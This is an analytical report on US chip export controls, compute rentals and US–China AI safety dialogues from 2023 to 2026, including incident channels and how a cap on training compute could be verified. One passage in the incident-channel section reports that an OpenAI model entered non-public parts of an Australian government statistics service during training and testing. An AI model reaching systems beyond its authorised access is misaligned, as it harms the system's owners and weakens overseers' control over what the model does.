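The Remote Access Security Act would matter even with the new rule in force, because it would let BIS regulate the remote use of chips directly. BIS controls rentals indirectly, by requiring a licence for chips that go to data centres abroad. That requirement does not cover chips that stay in the United States, and Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can lawfully build data centres there and use them from China. The bill would also give BIS a firmer legal basis if a cloud company argued in court that the 2009 opinion was right and renting is not an export.

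The GAIN AI Act has lost some of its purpose because BIS's January 2026 policy already requires exporters to certify that H200 sales to China won't delay American orders. But the act would be harder to undo, since BIS can change its policy at any time and only Congress could repeal the act.

### Whether supervised renting is safer than refusal

Patel and colleagues think it is often better to let Chinese developers rent chips outside China than to refuse them. American companies earn the profits, and the US government can monitor what the developers do and cut them off almost instantly. Chinese companies also have slightly less reason to switch to domestic chips. Patel and colleagues still favour some restrictions, particularly on chipmaking equipment.

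These advantages depend on who runs the data centre. An American company with servers in Virginia can keep records, answer a court order and close an account within minutes. Megaspeed was a foreign company that had reportedly borrowed money from its Chinese customer, and Nvidia needed more than one round of visits to find its chips. The government could have supervised these rentals but mostly did not, and before November 2026 nobody had to tell BIS how much computing power Chinese companies were renting.

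Supervision also works better when a company rents chips to run a chatbot than when it rents them to train a model. A chatbot needs chips every day, so a threat to cut the company off remains effective for as long as it has no other supplier. Training needs them only until the model is finished. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 11 weeks on 50,000 H100s, and the developer can then copy the weights to China in minutes. Officials would have to notice the run and judge its purpose before it ends. A cloud company can usually recognise a large training run from the number of chips and the traffic between them, but it can't tell from these whether the finished model will be used to write advertisements or to attack software.

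Refusal avoids that problem, but its benefit is limited. Suppose smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's compute, as Grunewald says, and perfect enforcement removed all of them. Chinese developers would have about half as much compute, which would delay them by about three months at the recent pace of progress. Companies that depend heavily on rented chips would lose more time, and the shortage would limit how many customers they could serve. Three months would still help defenders fix software before a new open-weight model appears. But the United States would lose a source of information about Chinese AI development and a threat it could use in a crisis.

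To prevent misuse by small groups, checking customers matters more than choosing whether to rent out computing power or refuse it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when they train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without adopting it. The November rule requires careful ownership checks, but a customer with no link to China or another embargoed country can pass them regardless of what it plans to do.

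BIS reviews rental applications case by case, so it could combine the two approaches. For example, it could refuse licences for the largest training clusters and approve smaller ones whose operators keep records and limit what customers run. BIS hasn't explained how it will decide, and operators with existing Chinese customers need an answer by 17 February.

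## US–China talks on AI safety while the controls were in force

BIS's rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the same day, and both governments said the two leaders discussed keeping AI under human control. Critics of the chip controls had predicted that such talks would get harder. That could mean that Beijing would refuse to discuss AI safety at all while Washington held back China's AI industry, or only that the two governments would trust each other too little to agree on anything difficult.

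American and Chinese leaders or officials discussed AI risks on six main occasions between November 2023 and November 2026, and the controls were in force throughout.

### Biden's talks with Beijing

President Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, three weeks after BIS published its tighter chip rule and two days before the rule took effect. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), the two countries recognised the need for formal talks on AI. Xi agreed to the talks although, by the Chinese account, he also told Biden that export controls seriously harmed China's legitimate interests.

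The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the delegations that met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the US delegation. It included officials from the Commerce Department, which runs the controls. China sent officials from its foreign ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, and the agencies responsible for science, economic planning, the internet and industry.

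*China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, compares the two sides' official accounts of the talks. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said they had objected strongly to American restrictions on China's AI industry, including those on chips. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no projects.

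Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, blames the Chinese delegation. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that the United States sent technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the same mismatch.

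Both accounts are American, and the list of delegations makes the contrast less sharp, since several Chinese technical agencies took part. But Geopolitechs notes that the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, with the technical agencies in a supporting role. China's own account also confirms the complaint about chips. Geneva is therefore the clearest case of the controls hindering talks on safety, although a first meeting might not have achieved much even without them.

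In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi criticised American technology restrictions at the same meeting, but the statement didn't depend on them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, point out that the statement wasn't a formal agreement. Each government already considered the policy sensible for its own reasons, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it.

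Two weeks later BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, and Beijing answered by banning mineral exports to the United States.

### The gap before the Beijing summit

The two governments planned a second round of talks but never held it. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) dates the standstill from the start of Trump's second term. Geopolitechs describes the new administration as lukewarm about safety talks and more interested in negotiating over chips and compute.

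Some prominent Chinese figures wanted the talks to resume. Concordia AI reports in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a revival at Davos in January 2026. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference a month later. On this evidence, the US was more reluctant than China in 2025, so Chinese anger about chips does not explain the gap in the talks well.

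Washington's interest in talks grew after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that AI could help attackers carry out large-scale attacks on American banks, and Singer expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House hadn't formally announced it by then, but Bessent had told CNBC that the countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The ministry didn't mention that purpose or any other limit on the agenda in its announcement.

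Trump sounded less committed. In a Fox News interview that Geopolitechs quotes, he said they had discussed guardrails, but that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other". This is close to what critics of a race predict, although Trump was talking about competition in general, not chips.

It is unclear whether the leaders discussed chip controls. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said they were not a major topic. According to Fudan University, Trump first told reporters that the issue "didn't come up", then that it "did come up" and that something could happen. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) suggests that Beijing felt less need for relief because it was making progress towards self-sufficiency.

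### The incident channel of September 2026

Bessent had expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks of the summit, but they began after about eighteen. In June, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and deliberately erecting barriers to cooperation.

On 20 September, Bessent and Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. In ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), he called more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" very important. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Greer said the talks had excluded controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing had most consistently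 wanted to reopen.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Beijing was therefore willing to discuss AI safety with the officials who negotiate tariffs, even though those officials wouldn't discuss chips. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation had used the safety talks to bring up the export controls.

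Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments' summaries agree on the main points: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another exchange in or by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither government listed any change to the chip controls.

The summaries use different names for the technology. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout and lists the dialogue seventh of eight results.

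The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Three days after the visit ended, Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. This disagreement began before the 2026 dialogue and would remain if the chip controls ended.

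Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during internal training and testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials might think it was an attack. A quick message could prevent that misunderstanding, but only if US officials knew the event was serious enough to report and Chinese officials believed the explanation.

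### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them. A week later, the governments still had not announced a date for the November exchange, and it is unclear whether the exchange took place separately from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen.

After that meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But in the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says only that the countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always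 remains under human control". The account doesn't mention a military agreement.

Xinhua doesn't mention chips either. Bessent said that Trump had taken a "very firm line" and that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug despite fresh friction over the new restrictions.

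| Contact | Confirmed by both sides | Reported only by the US | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | A plan for official talks on AI | – | Xi objected to export controls |
| Geneva, May 2024 | A discussion of AI risks, with no agreement | The US raised China's misuse of AI | China objected to them |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | – | Xi criticised them, but they were not part of the statement |
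| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | Its aim is to keep models from non-state actors | Trump gave conflicting answers |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Both sides will say "super intelligence" | Excluded, according to Greer |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A discussion of human control over AI | Humans must be involved in major military decisions | Bessent said Trump held firm; the Chinese account leaves them out |

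### Whether pressure makes agreement more likely

McGuire agrees with critics of the controls that China is very unlikely to accept a serious safety agreement now, but he wants tighter controls. In his view, the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. As long as it thinks it can catch up, it will reject any limit that might stop it from doing so. He would have the United States hold narrow talks on safety while closing every gap in the controls, until China's lag grew from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He thinks Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both countries.

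McGuire compares this with nuclear diplomacy. He writes that the United States and the Soviet Union achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, but agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months of it. Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout that period, so an embargo doesn't rule out agreements on safety. But McGuire attributes those agreements to a crisis that frightened both sides, not to American pressure.

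His target for the lag is ambitious. He expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026, a fiftyfold gap. If effective compute grows 17-fold a year, as in the earlier estimate of how compute affects the lag between models, that gap would put China behind by:

12 × ln(50) ÷ ln(17) ≈ 17 months

Even this assumes that Chinese developers lose all the American chips they now own, rent or smuggle. They could also shorten the lag by training their models on answers from American models.

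Even if the pressure worked, McGuire doesn't explain why a United States with a two-year lead would accept limits on its own models. He says no agreement could be verified today, but expects China to comply later for fear that the United States would use superior models to catch it cheating. Nobody has shown that AI models can detect a secret training run in another country.

The talks so far are weak evidence for McGuire's strategy. He writes that Beijing had long sought a dialogue, so it didn't need pressure to agree to one. The 2026 dialogue also followed a partial loosening of the controls. Bessent has nevertheless made a similar argument, telling CNBC that China wanted to discuss guardrails because of America's lead.

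### Trading chips for safety commitments

Another idea is "chips for safety", in which the United States would relax its controls on advanced chips if China promised stronger safety measures. Washington would be offering something Beijing has repeatedly asked for. In return, Chinese leaders might accept measures they would otherwise refuse, such as inspections or limits on releasing dangerous models.

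Singer thinks Washington should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. He would limit the dialogue to extreme risks that neither government can contain alone, starting with how to test models for them. He thinks this is more realistic than in 2024 because China now invests more in safety research. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said their results were similar to his company's.

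Trading chips for safety commitments is risky for Washington because it can't take the chips back once China has them, while a Chinese company could stop following a safety rule without outsiders noticing. The chips would also help train the models that the rule was meant to make safe. Washington could reduce the risk by releasing chips in yearly batches after inspections, much as the proposed Secure Chips Agreement would make access depend on verifiable assurances. But Beijing would then have to rely on a supplier that had changed its policy several times in two years.

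The H200 sales are the closest thing to a trial of using chips as a bargaining tool. The Trump administration approved them without any known request for a safety commitment, and Beijing then kept most of the chips out. An older chip with many conditions attached therefore seems to offer little leverage. Nvidia's newest chips might offer more, but selling them would also be riskier for the United States.

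MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the dialogue. They want only regular meetings where specialists compare their tests and safeguards, not a negotiation. Either government could then adopt a good idea without waiting for the other. They also think Washington shouldn't use the talks to pressure China into restricting its open-weight models, because Beijing would see this as another way to hold its industry back.

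That would make the talks easier to sustain, but it would leave out one of the main routes to misuse. Small groups can download Chinese open-weight models, and Bessent said the dialogue was meant to keep powerful models from such groups. The two Brookings authors would discuss only how to make open-weight models more secure, and they admit that nobody has solved that problem.

American controls now also limit cooperation on cybersecurity. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of defenders that included no Chinese institutions, and it refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Such a model would help Chinese banks and hospitals defend themselves, but it could also help China's intelligence services attack others.

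### Chinese views of controls and cooperation

Officially, China supports dialogue and presents it as part of a more stable relationship with the United States. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the September summit that the two countries would "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called for a "race to the top" on safety.

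The scholars at Fudan University call the chip issue the most practical and easily checked test of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. They argue that China won't accept conditional approval of chip sales as a substitute for fair market access. They also write that the requirement to send H200s through the United States for testing has increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden "backdoors". Even so, they expect small steps on particular issues rather than a general relaxation of the controls.

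Concordia AI summarises four analyses by other Chinese experts, published around Trump's May visit. In its summaries, none of the experts makes chip sales a condition for cooperation on safety.

- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks the story of an AI race increases mistrust. She considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggests joint exercises, exchanges on how to test models, and a way to communicate about incidents.
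- Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would extend the statement on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and turn it into detailed operating rules. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.
- Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants both sides to report incidents and compare tests, but says China wouldn't accept rules defined by the United States alone. She also warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models or cloud services.
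- The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, argues that only China and the United States can lead the world towards effective rules, and cites Mythos as a sign of how fast the risks are growing.

These are not official positions, but scholars at such institutions help shape the debate in China. Their proposals are close to those of Singer and the Brookings authors. The incident channel that the governments announced in September also resembles one of Xiao's suggestions. Experts in both countries seem to think some cooperation is possible without settling the dispute over chips.

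Some commentators in the Chinese press were more suspicious. Asia Times reported before the September summit that they thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and that they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. BIS tightened the controls two months later.

### What the sequence of talks can show

Beijing was willing to talk while the controls were in force, contrary to the prediction that it would refuse. Xi agreed to the Geneva talks within weeks of the October 2023 rule, and his government agreed to a new dialogue in 2026 while almost all of the main restrictions remained. In November 2026, Xi met Trump three days after BIS released its new rule.

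The record can't rule out that the controls harmed the talks. The United States had eased the controls in the months before the dialogue resumed, by allowing H200 sales, and the two countries had agreed on a trade truce. Beijing might have refused a dialogue if Washington had been tightening the rules that winter.

Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model explains the agreement to hold a dialogue at least as well as the H200 approval does. Trump approved the H200 sales in December 2025, but the US and China announced no dialogue for the next five months. They agreed to one about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. However, governments tend to save announcements for summits, and Trump had been planning the Beijing trip since the previous autumn, so the timing doesn't show what led to the agreement.

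The agreements also require very little. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Neither government has accepted a limit on what its companies may train, or promised to let the other inspect anything. Even two governments that deeply distrusted each other could have signed these agreements. The record is therefore consistent with the prediction that controls prevent more difficult agreements, but it doesn't prove it, because Kratsios's hostility to global governance and China's long reluctance to accept arms control could have the same effect.

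The November 2026 rule should provide better evidence, because it is the first major tightening since the dialogue resumed. If Beijing now cancels meetings, or uses them to complain about chips as it did in Geneva, critics will have a stronger case. If technical exchanges continue, the controls will look like less of an obstacle. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What a limit on training would require

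The agreements so far work without inspectors because each government has its own reasons to keep them. Neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war, for example. But if they agreed to limit how much compute developers may use to train a model, each would want proof that the other was complying, because either side could gain an advantage by secretly breaking the limit.

Suppose both governments banned training runs above 10²⁷ operations. A developer that wanted to break the ban in secret, and was willing to take a year over it, would need enough H100s to exceed that number in 31.5 million seconds. At 30% of their rated speed, that is:

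10²⁷ ÷ (31.5 million × 990 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 107,000 H100s

At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips would use about 150 megawatts, about half the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the developer would need only about 10,700 chips and 15 megawatts, and the site would look much like an ordinary data centre. A higher limit is therefore easier to check, but it allows more powerful models. The governments would also have to lower the limit as algorithms improved.

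To check such a limit, inspectors would need to know where the chips are and whether anyone is using them for a large training run. Export controls can help locate the chips, because a few companies make nearly all the best ones and licences record who bought them. Location checks could then show whether the chips had moved. If China could buy chips from many suppliers without a licence, inspectors would have no reliable starting count.

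But the controls also create a reason to hide chips. CNAS's median estimate was that smugglers brought 140,000 into China in 2024 alone:

140,000 ÷ 10,700 ≈ 13

That would be enough for about 13 secret training runs a year, each of 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company couldn't show smuggled chips to inspectors without exposing its suppliers to prosecution and itself to American sanctions. An agreement might have to include an amnesty for chips already in China, which would reward the companies that had broken the rules.

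American export records don't cover chips that China makes for itself. If the controls lead Chinese developers to use more Huawei chips, inspectors will need information from Huawei and its factories, which only Beijing can give them. Chinese officials would also be suspicious of any tracking system that Nvidia or the US government designed alone. Engineers from both countries would probably have to design one together and let each other check it for backdoors.

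The United States would have to accept inspections as well. Most of the chips to be inspected are in American data centres. Companies there would worry that Chinese inspectors might steal their model weights or learn their training methods, and the Trump administration already rejects anything resembling international control of AI.
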